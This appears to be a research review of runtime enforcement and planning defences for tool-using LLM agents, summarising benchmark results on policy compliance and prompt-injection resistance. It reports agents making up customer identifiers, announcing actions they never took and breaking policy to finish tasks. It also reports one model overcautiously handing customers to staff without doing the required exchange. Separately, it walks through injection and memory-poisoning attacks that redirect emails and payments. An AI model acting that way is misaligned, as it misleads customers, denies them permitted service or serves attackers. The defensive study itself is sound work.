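The plan's structure also affects how much the engine has to recheck when a step fails, because every later step that depends on the failed one must be checked again. In a chain of eight steps, each equally likely to fail, a failure affects 4.5 steps on average, including the failed one. With two separate chains of four steps, the average is 2.5.

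An engine can start again without discarding finished work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes comparing the old and new plans and keeping results whose inputs have not changed. *OceanMind* (2026) describes an agent system for analysing ocean data that already keeps valid results in a similar way. The system puts a repaired plan through the same validation as the first, and stops with an explicit failure if no valid repair exists. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) allows one replan when the inputs to a protected action are out of date, then checks the inputs again in case they changed while the model was planning.

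None of these automatic checks counts as the customer's consent. If the new plan still only cancels the booking but retrieves a record at a different point, the airline could reasonably keep the original approval. But if the new plan replaces a card refund with travel credit, the customer has to decide again. The approval should specify which changes the engine may make on its own.

### Using an earlier approval again

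Asking for approval every time can waste a reviewer's effort when the same case comes back. Guarded Commits allows the system to reuse a decision if the policy version is the same, the present case matches the earlier one, and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve it. Code changes match if they are for the same project, are identical after their format is standardized, and have the same results from tests and other automatic checks.

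When an earlier approval supports a new action, the system creates a new approval record rather than reusing the old one. The new record contains hashes of the current evidence and object and a link to the earlier decision. The adapter checks it against the same conditions as a fresh approval. Each action therefore has its own authorization, even when one person's judgment supports several actions, which preserves the protection against using an approval twice.

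Reusing an approval is safe only if the comparison includes everything that mattered to the reviewer. If it left out the test results, approval of a change that had passed its tests could carry over to the same change after it started failing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require exact matches and send everything else back to a person. Exact matching can cause extra reviews, but an overly loose comparison could authorize an action that nobody would have approved.

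## Benchmark experiments on ordinary workflows

Enforcement raises task completion only if enough blocked runs recover to offset those that would have succeeded by breaking a rule. How often blocked runs recover varies widely across experiments. In one, agents with a checker almost never reached the goal within the rules, while in another the best agent did so in 88% of airline tasks. Nearly all of these experiments used the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench or τ²-bench, so differences in agents, checkers and scoring probably account for most of the variation.

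### How many successes break a rule

The possible loss depends on how many successful runs break a rule when nothing enforces it. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times per task on the original tau-bench, without enforcement. They then removed every success in which the agent broke the policy, misinformed the customer, misread the request or left a question unanswered.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, clean successes | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean successes |
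|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail on the benchmark's own score, but well below it when dirty successes were excluded. Reliability fell even more. For example, GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% cleanly on all four.

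An engine that checks tool calls would not prevent all of these successes. Cao and colleagues sorted the errors in the airline successes by hand and found that 54% of GPT-5's errors concerned its actions, such as making a forbidden change or announcing an action it never took, compared with 39% for Mistral-Large-3 and 33% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. The remaining errors were in the conversation, where the agent misquoted the policy, invented a price or misunderstood the customer. In such a run, an engine could allow every tool call and the agent would still misinform the customer.

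### A language model as the checker

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes on tau-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs. In the simplest, the model's tool calls ran directly. In the other two, the model also wrote a short plan at each turn and then, under a different prompt, verified its own proposed action. The verification prompt included the policy in only one of these two designs. If the verifier rejected an action, it returned a critique and the model tried again. After three attempts in a turn, the action was accepted by default.

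| Model and domain | Completion, no verifier | Completion, verifier with policy | Compliant success, no verifier | Compliant success, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed completion. Compliant success was close to zero with or without it, and the highest figure in any setting was 5.3%. The "verifier tax" of the paper's title was therefore mostly extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the simplest design.

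Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail, which is hard to reconcile with a compliant success rate of 0.6%. The model completed about 74 retail tasks under the verifier with the policy, and all but about two contained a violation. Default acceptance explains little of this discrepancy. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached a third rejection in one turn, and ending those episodes as failures would have changed one result.

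The most likely explanation is that the verifier and the final audit checked for different things. More than 93% of this model's safety failures in retail involved identifiers it had made up. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the lookup, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. A script can catch made-up identifiers by comparing each one with earlier tool results, but a model reading the conversation often cannot tell where an identifier came from. The 94.1% probably covers only the violations the verifier could recognise.

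Recovery looks poor in these runs. With the policy-reading verifier, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in 21% of the airline runs that had an intervention, and GLM-4-9B reached it in 6% of the retail runs that had one. Interventions here include tool errors, and successes include non-compliant ones. When only safety rejections are counted, recovery in retail was zero, but GPT-OSS-20B had only three such cases.

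The models' general weakness accounts for much of this. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, slightly less often than runs with neither (21.3%). Runs with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

Allowing more turns would not have helped many more runs finish either. In a separate retail test, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and longer limits added nothing. The same model had completed about 21% of retail tasks under a 15-turn limit in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of runs are not comparable because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but a gap that wide makes any single figure from this set-up hard to trust.

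Other model-based checkers have lowered compliant success more clearly. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether text follows a given policy, on agents running Qwen3-32B. It raised conformance in retail from 38% to 77%, but compliant success fell from 26% to 10%. A study by He and colleagues used NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, to have the agent's own model judge each call against the policy. Across four models and three benchmarks, compliant success rose in three of the twelve combinations and fell in nine. Apart from chance, a checker can lower compliant success only by blocking runs that would otherwise have succeeded and complied, so false blocks are the likely cause, at least for a fall as large as DynaGuard's.

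### A program as the checker

Agent-C, which uses a solver to check each call against formal rules, produced much better results on the same benchmark. Kamath and colleagues ran each task three times. They count a run toward "utility" only if it finishes the task and follows the policy, which the other studies would call compliant success. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, average conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

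The conformance averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On ordinary tasks alone, both models followed the policy in about 86% of runs without Agent-C. The utility averages are also higher than the results for each domain would suggest. When those results are weighted by the number of tasks, utility rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, still a gain of about three points.

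The results for each domain allow a rough estimate of recovery, meaning the share of runs that used to break a rule but now succeed without breaking one. The estimate is the rise in compliant success divided by the share of runs that used to break a rule. It assumes that Agent-C blocked no compliant run by mistake and that everything else went as before.

| Model and domain | Runs that broke a rule, unguarded | Compliant success, unguarded | Compliant success, Agent-C | Implied recovery |
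|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 76.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 65.3% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 42% |

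The small models gained most because they started with the most violations. The last column is uncertain for the frontier models because it rests on differences of a few points, but the 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks deserves attention. Its utility rose by 1.5 points, but utility excludes successes that broke a rule, so raw completion would have fallen if more than 1.5% of the unguarded runs had reached the goal by breaking a rule. In the tests by He and colleagues, 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's unguarded airline runs did so, which suggests that Sonnet's raw completion may well have fallen.

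Stricter enforcement did not always produce a higher compliant success rate. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B reached 38.7% with AgentSpec, the simpler rule checker, and 35.8% with Agent-C, even though AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of runs. This was the only one of the six Qwen3 comparisons in which AgentSpec had the higher rate.

Results also depended on how Agent-C requested another call. Qwen3-8B reached 42.1% on retail tasks and 39.3% on airline tasks when the engine could back up within a half-written call, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% when it had to resend the whole prompt. Agent-C took an average of 480 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds for the unguarded agent.

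### A monitor combined with a verified plan

Soteria adds a formally checked plan to the monitor. The tests by He and colleagues covered 207 tasks, with 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files, documents and terminal commands. Each model attempted each task once. Each cell in the table lists raw completion without enforcement, compliant success without enforcement, and Soteria's result, in that order. Soteria's runs broke no rules, so its completion and compliant success are the same.

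| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 34.0 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 20.2 / 35.1 | 11.6 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 28.0 / 62.0 | 37.7 / 34.2 / 45.6 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0 / 70.0 | 38.6 / 31.6 / 56.1 | 16.3 / 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 52.0 / 88.0 | 53.5 / 46.5 / 90.4 | 30.2 / 11.6 / 18.6 |

On airline and retail tasks, Soteria raised both raw completion and compliant success for every model. This is the strongest evidence that required steps need not reduce the number of tasks completed. However, blocking bad calls cannot explain all of the improvement. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 had 53 compliant successes in retail and broke a rule in 14 other runs. If all 14 had become compliant successes, the total would have been 67 of 114. With Soteria it was 103, so at least 36 of the additional successes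 had another cause.

He and colleagues found that the unguarded model was too cautious. It made the expected change to the database in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to human staff. In one task, it identified the customer, found the order and looked up the products over 11 calls, then passed the customer to a person without making the exchange. With Soteria, it made the exchange, also in 11 calls, because the plan named the tool and its arguments.

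The unguarded agent tested by He and colleagues was also a weak starting point. Its compliant success rate in retail was 46.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, reached 76.5% without a guard in experiments by Kamath and colleagues. The benchmark versions and rules differ, but He and colleagues also ran their models at low reasoning effort and used the same model to play the customer. With more favorable settings, the agent might make fewer mistakes for a plan to fix.

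#### What the monitor adds

The researchers ran an ablation with two models on the airline tasks, adding one part of the system at a time. The results help separate the effect of the plan from that of the monitor.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: completion / compliant success | Gemini 3 Flash: completion / compliant success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, unchecked | 54% / 44% | 58% / 32% |
| With plan verification | 56% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
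| With prepared sub-plans | 54% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
| With runtime monitor | 60% / 60% | 62% / 62% |

Verifying the plan added little, since the model could still depart from it. Adding the monitor made the largest difference to compliant success. This step is also the closest these experiments come to a direct test of enforcement, because it keeps the plan and adds only the monitor. Before it, 10 of GPT-5.4-mini's 50 runs broke a rule and two of those 10 reached the goal, which puts the break-even recovery rate at 20%. With the monitor, compliant successes rose by five, an implied recovery rate of 50%, and completion went up. Gemini 3 Flash had broken a rule in 21 runs and reached the goal in 12 of them. Its compliant successes then rose by the same number, so completion stayed at 62%.

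One attempt at 50 tasks is a small sample, and a repeat experiment shows how misleading it can be. He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8%, down from 60% in the main test, while AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and the unguarded agent 35.2%. The confidence intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap. At least for this small model, a plain rule monitor achieved most of Soteria's improvement over a prompt.

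But in the main test, AgentSpec lowered compliant success in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, including all eight outside the airline domain. Claude Opus 4.6's rate in retail fell from 46.5% to 37.7%. Some of these differences amount to a single task, but the results do not support assuming that a rule monitor never lowers compliant success.

#### The loss on Toolathlon

On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks (30.2%) without enforcement and 8 (18.6%) with Soteria, but its compliant successes rose from 5 to 8. Claude Haiku 4.5's completions also fell, from 7 to 4, while its compliant successes rose from 2 to 4.

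Opus broke a rule in 19 unguarded runs and still completed eight of them, so the break-even recovery rate was 42%. Guarding would have raised completion only if Opus had recovered more often than that. The three extra compliant successes imply a recovery rate of about 16%, which is consistent with the fall in Opus's completion rate.

Whether the lost completions matter depends on the rules. Toolathlon's most common violations were writing a file without first looking at the folder and failing to read the file back afterwards. In one unguarded run, Gemini 3 Flash broke three rules in two calls when it fetched some results, wrote them to a file and stopped. An operator who needed only a correct file might resent losing runs like that, but an operator whose agent could overwrite somebody's unfinished work would be more willing to lose them. Some completions may also have been lost because rules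 were too strict, such as the one on deleting data files.

#### Cost and scoring

Soteria made customer service tasks more expensive because it replanned at every turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32, and a retail task $0.64 instead of $0.37. On Toolathlon, where one plan serves the whole job, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. Cost per compliant success is a fairer comparison. By that measure, Soteria was more expensive for airline tasks ($0.90 against $0.61) but less expensive for retail ($0.71 against $0.80) and Toolathlon ($2.32 against $8.36). The planner also added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn to customers' waiting time.

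A conformance score of 100% shows only that Soteria's monitor worked, because the formulas the monitor enforces also decide whether a run conforms. This scoring also puts NeMo Guardrails at a disadvantage, because its judge read the full policy and lost marks wherever its reading differed from the formulas. Raw completion is decided by the benchmarks' own checks, so the rise from 64% to 88% and the fall from 30.2% to 18.6% stand even if one disputes the formulas.

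### What a plan contributes without enforcement

If much of Soteria's gain came from guidance, a good plan should help even when nothing enforces it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on τ²-bench. A harness is the software around a model, including any planning and checking. The researchers wrote a plan for each retail task by hand and gave it to the agent as advice. In control runs, they replaced the plan with the same number of shuffled words from the policy, so that prompt length could not explain any difference.

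In 265 matched pairs of runs across four models and 23 tasks, real plans raised completion by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled text (90% interval, 1.15 to 13.36). The gain was 13 points on the more complex half of the tasks and two points on the simpler half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-Turbo each gained about 13 points, whereas Kimi-32K lost about one. If either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-Turbo is removed, the interval for the average gain includes zero.

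These plans may make planning look more useful than it is. Nobody recorded what their writer knew, so they could reflect knowledge that an agent would not have at the start of a real conversation. When the models wrote their own plans, Qwen-Turbo did at least as well as with the supplied ones, but the other three tended to do worse. The average gain of seven points is also much smaller than the 37 points that Claude Opus 4.6 gained in retail with Soteria. Part of that difference may come from how the model receives the plan, since Soteria updates it as results come in.

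### A check at the end of the run

Zhang and colleagues also tested a check that is cheaper than any monitor. After the agent had finished, the same model read up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided without access to the database whether the task looked complete. In retail, the check withheld 83 of 137 invalid results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and it cost less than one cent per run. The share of runs in which the system accepted a wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. Withholding the 16 correct results lowered the completion rate by seven percentage points.

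On six airline tasks, the check again caught 61% of invalid results, but it also withheld 7 of the 17 correct ones. A result counted as correct if its outcome was right, even if the agent hadn't followed the procedure.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Zhang and colleagues put a price on accepting a wrong result but not on withholding a correct one, so the following break-even is not theirs, although it uses their counts. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong result, W the loss from withholding a correct one, and h the cost of dealing with any withheld result. In retail, the check pays for itself, leaving aside its own small running cost, if

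83L > 16W + 99h.

If handling withheld results costs nothing, the check is worthwhile only when L, the loss from accepting a wrong result, is more than 16/83 (about 19%) of W, the loss from withholding a correct one. For the airline counts, the threshold is 7/25, or 28%. Handling is rarely free, though. Suppose a clerk spends $5 of working time on each withheld result, and correct ones then go through with no further harm. The check is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong result costs more than 99 × $5 / 83, or about $6.

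A final check cannot stop an agent from skipping a step. By the time the check runs, the agent may already have sent a refund or cancelled a booking, and rejecting the result does not undo either. A final check suits work that somebody can still hold back, such as a draft or a report.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that combined plans, repairs, memory, restrictions on tool use and the final check. It completed 36% of retail runs, compared with 38% for the plain agent, and cost more than five times as much. The two percentages cover somewhat different runs, but there is no sign that combining the controls helped.

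### A fixed program on travel planning

The Source Code Agent does not let the model choose the order of steps. Qiu and colleagues tested it on TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan an itinerary that meets a traveller's requirements and follows common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. It passed 35.56% of tasks, while ATLAS, a multi-agent system that enforces the rules through prompts, passed 18.00% using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The Source Code Agent averaged 10.2 steps, compared with 14.0 for a ReAct agent.

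Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations for their system and 275 for ATLAS. Elsewhere they describe the 275 as a rate per 1,000 tasks, so the two figures may not cover the same number of tasks. It is still believable that their system commits fewer violations, because code that checks for repeated restaurants rejects them every time.

This result depended on a program written by an expert who knew what kind of task was coming. The comparison therefore shows what a business might gain by coding a procedure it already understands. It provides little evidence about an agent that has to work out the procedure for itself. Almost two-thirds of the itineraries still failed, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay outside the coded rules.

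### Why the results differ

| Control | Agent models | Checker | Help after a block | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier on each action | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | The agent's own model | A critique and up to three attempts | Right database, with no violation in a separate audit |
| Agent-C | Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Formal rules and a solver | New attempts, then an error message | Right database, with the policy followed |
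| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 4.6 | Formal rules | The reason, and the remaining steps of the plan | Right outcome, with no enforced formula broken |
| Final check | Six models in retail, five in airline | The agent's own model | None | Right outcome |
| Source Code Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Checks in a fixed program | Whatever the programmer provides | Itinerary meets the requirements |

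Model strength accounts for part of the gap. An agent that completes at best a quarter of its tasks will rarely finish one after an interruption. But Qwen3-8B, which is no larger than GLM-4-9B, reached 42% compliant success in retail under Agent-C, while GLM-4-9B reached 3% under its verifier. Recovery also did not rise steadily with model strength under Agent-C. A small model often breaks a rule through a simple omission, such as opening an order before identifying the customer, and an error message is enough to correct it. A stronger model's remaining violations may come from harder cases. None of the experiments used the best models of late 2026, which may break fewer rules and recover more often.

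The type of checker matters more consistently. Formal rules catch every violation they describe, while a model misses some and wrongly flags some acceptable actions. The best-controlled evidence comes from comparing Agent-C, which uses formal rules, with DynaGuard, which uses a model, on the same agent, tasks and simulated customer. Qwen3-32B reached 53% compliant success in retail with Agent-C and 10% with DynaGuard.

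Advice to the agent after a block probably matters too, though no experiment isolates its effect. In the runs that used up all three attempts, Sah and colleagues' verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent kept making the same mistake. Soteria's monitor identifies the missing call and shows the agent the rest of the plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70% on airline tasks with Soteria and 26% with AgentSpec, which has no plan to show the agent. That difference includes the plan's other effects, so it is a loose upper limit on the gain from better advice after a block.

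A benchmark's scoring rules can determine the result before any checker runs. In the audit by Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B scored zero for compliant success without a verifier because invented identifiers and missing confirmations counted as violations. The airline formulas of He and colleagues contain no rule about the customer's approval, so an agent that cancelled without asking could count as a compliant success under their scoring but as a violation in the audit. The rules of Kamath and colleagues fall between the two, requiring approval but accepting the agent's own record of it.

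The experiments also used different models to simulate the customer. Sah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with random variation in its replies, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simulated customer who gives the wrong details or leaves early can ruin a run even when no engine is used. Cao and colleagues found that their simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to act. An agent that cancels without asking avoids this problem, so the fault penalizes only agents that follow the procedure.

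## Experiments on fixed plans as a defence against planted instructions

Most of the experiments so far involved honest customers and ordinary tasks, but researchers have also tested fixed plans as a security measure for agents that read emails, files and web pages an attacker may have written. How much fixed plans hinder harmless work depends largely on how often an agent has to read such material before it can decide what to do next.

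### Fixed steps, changeable arguments

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and send the summary to the address in the file. The user approves this plan, which a model wrote before anything opened the file:

```
text    = read_file("report.txt")
summary = reader_model("Summarise this", text)
address = reader_model("Find the recipient's address", text)
send_email(address, summary)
```

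The reader model has no tools and can only return text. If the report contains a planted instruction to delete a folder or make a payment, the reader model may be misled by it but can't carry it out. The model that wrote the plan never sees the report, so it can't add a step in response, and the engine runs only these four lines.

The attacker can still influence the address and the summary. Planted text might lead the reader model to return the wrong address, or the attacker might replace the address in the file without planting any instruction. The engine would then run the four approved steps in the approved order and send the summary to a stranger. Security researchers say such a plan has control-flow integrity, because outside material can't change which steps the plan allows, but lacks data-flow integrity, because it can still change the values those steps use.

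Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call the basic design "plan-then-execute" in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a named boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry could change the body of the email but not the recipient, because the plan fixed the recipient's address before the agent read the calendar. In the report example, the recipient comes from the file, so the same design gives less protection. A person approving a plan should therefore check both which tools it calls and where each important argument comes from.

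Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe ways to limit what the reader model can pass on. If an agent is collecting invoices, a separate reader can examine each file and answer only yes or no. Instructions in a malicious file could cause it to be counted as an invoice, but they could not send the agent to other files. An email address is harder to restrict, although the engine could accept only addresses from the user's contacts. None of these designs helps if the user unknowingly pastes malicious text into the request, because the planner trusts the request.

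### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind defence that Nikolaou and colleagues built on, also protects the arguments of tool calls. It uses a reader model like the one above, and the interpreter that runs the plan attaches a record to every value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes these records as showing where the data originated and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against that tool's policy.

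In the report example, `address` and `summary` would both carry a record that they came from the file. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient either come from the user's request or already have permission to read the content. A stranger's address that appears only in the file would meet neither condition, so the engine would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

The user asked for the summary to go to the address in the file, but a record of origin looks the same whether the report's author or an attacker wrote that address. A rule strict enough to stop the attack therefore also stops the harmless task. The operator can allow the harmless task by asking a person or by declaring the file trustworthy, but declaring it trustworthy removes the protection if an attacker has edited the file.

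Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that data-tracking defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing the original tests of CaMeL and FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. They think this measure is unfair to the defences, for reasons discussed below.

### Tasks that need decisions during the run

AgentDojo is an easy test of fixed plans. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool result. An agent asked to pay the bill in a named file, for example, can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. An agent that failed the six tasks that require a change of plan could still complete 94% of the total.

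AgentDyn, from February 2026, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and each requires the agent to make decisions during the run. For instance, the bank might refuse a payment over $500 until the customer verifies the account with a one-time code sent by email. The agent then has to find the email and enter the code, although the original request mentioned neither. Each task also contains at least one legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a message explaining how to download an invoice. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

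Three of the ten defences that Li and colleagues tested depend on decisions made at the start. CaMeL fixes the whole program. Tool Filter fixes only the list of tools, removing those that seem irrelevant to the request. DRIFT writes an initial plan with constraints, but a second component can allow departures from it. The table gives benign completion on AgentDyn for five of the twelve models.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Tool Filter | DRIFT |
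|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 36.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models. Tool Filter did little better because it often removed tools the agent later needed, such as the email tool for fetching a code. Agents kept more of their ability with DRIFT, and Qwen3-235B even did better with it than without it. But DRIFT failed almost completely with GPT-5.1, which is hard to explain by planning alone and suggests that the fit between model and software also matters.

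Li and colleagues compare AgentDyn with AgentDojo using runs under attack. In those runs, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks on each benchmark. With most of the defences they compared, it completed more than half on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it completed 27% with DRIFT, 5% with Tool Filter and none with CaMeL. The closest comparison on AgentDojo without attacks comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks under FIDES without human approval and 72% with no defence.

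CaMeL's zero shouldn't be read as an estimate of what an ordinary business would lose, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a plan based only on the request was unlikely to cover and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. A careful planner could also have written a branch for a one-time code, which is a common requirement. The loss in practice would depend on the share of tasks that need unforeseen steps, which is 6% in AgentDojo and 100% in AgentDyn.

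### What a low attack rate can hide

On AgentDyn, attacks on agents protected by CaMeL never succeeded. As with conformance, a program that refused every request would have scored just as well. Similarly, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o with ProtectAI, a filter that looks for planted instructions in tool results. But the agent also completed none of the tasks when there was no attack, because the filter could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

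A low attack rate may also be due more to the model than to the defence. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, and the standard attack succeeded in 0.9% of cases. Attacks that Li and colleagues tailored to the scenarios raised the rate only to 3.0%. CaMeL therefore had few successful attacks to prevent, and it stopped the agent from completing any tasks.

The defence may still be worth using. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on attacks lags behind research on defences, so their tests may understate the danger to an undefended model. A fixed plan prevents any attack, including one nobody has tried yet, from adding steps. An operator might accept completing far fewer tasks in exchange for that guarantee if a single unauthorized payment would be ruinous. But to judge the trade-off, the operator needs the benign completion rate with and without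 the defence, for the same model and tasks.

### Planning around the data rules

FIDES and its successor, Prudentia, track data much as CaMeL does, but they let the planner choose its next step after each tool result. Software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It replaces untrusted content with a named variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the content.

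If the planner needs to read the content to decide what to do, it can open the variable. The engine then treats the planner's context as untrusted and requires a person to approve any consequential action it proposes, unless the action only sends data to people who already have permission to read it. The engine therefore doesn't hold the agent to a fixed list of steps, but it stops untrusted text from triggering a consequential action unless a rule or a person allows it.

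In FIDES, the planner isn't given these rules, so it may open variables unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia by adding the rules to the tool descriptions and requiring the planner to justify opening a variable. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of content, which the system then treats as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list whose ten items each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user has to read the email carefully, because the endorsement would also cover any planted instruction in it.

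Kolluri and colleagues measured how many tasks each agent completed without any approvals, and how many approvals it needed across all its completed tasks when approvals were unlimited. The basic agent in their comparison has no data labels, so a person must approve every consequential action. They used benign AgentDojo runs and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Agent | GPT-5, no approvals | GPT-5, unlimited approvals | Approvals used by GPT-5 | GPT-4o, no approvals |
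|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 | 28.0% |
| Basic with data labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 | 38.4% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 | 50.3% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 | 42.5% |

This is the basis of their complaint about earlier comparisons. Researchers usually compare a defended agent that may not ask for help with an undefended one that may do anything. With GPT-5, FIDES completes 57% of tasks in that comparison and the undefended agent completes 72%. But if the basic agent needs a person's permission for every consequential action, it completes only 35% on its own. The right comparison depends on what the operator would otherwise do. An operator who would otherwise let the undefended agent run freely does lose 15 points by using FIDES.

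Prudentia with GPT-5 completed as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. When it could ask for approval, it needed fewer than one for every ten completed tasks. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra planning, because FIDES and Prudentia both outperformed the basic agent even when approvals were unlimited. The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and it needed about three times as many approvals.

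The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the type of task, while the basic agent with data labels cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents. Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals by assuming that a person would approve every blocked action in a successful run. They did not count requests in failed runs, where agents often proposed the same forbidden action repeatedly, so a real user would probably see more requests than the table shows.

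### Plans that span several requests

An attack can be stored in an agent's memory and do harm in a later run. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, Monday's run does no harm, but Tuesday's payment goes to the attacker, even though Tuesday's plan could be exactly what the user wanted.

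SPA writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. It stores earlier results with labels for secrecy and trustworthiness, and shows the planner only a description of each result, such as "invoice details from Monday's request". When the engine executes the plan, it fetches the actual values along with their labels. A summary of an untrusted invoice is also labelled untrusted, so an attacker can't use the reader model to make bad data look reliable.

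Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version in which they split each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. Every run used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. They ran the system with and without its checks on data labels, but the planner saw no tool results or stored values in either case.

| Setting | Benign completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
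| Single request, plan and data checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, plan only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, plan and data checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, fixing the plan left only four successful attacks in 949 runs. The data checks stopped those four but reduced benign completion by 24 percentage points. They rejected about 53% of plans before execution, usually because a plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. SPA then ended the run, since it does not let the planner revise a rejected plan. Girrens and Wang chose this rule so that nobody can adjust an unsafe plan repeatedly until it passes. Soteria, by contrast, allows up to eight retries.

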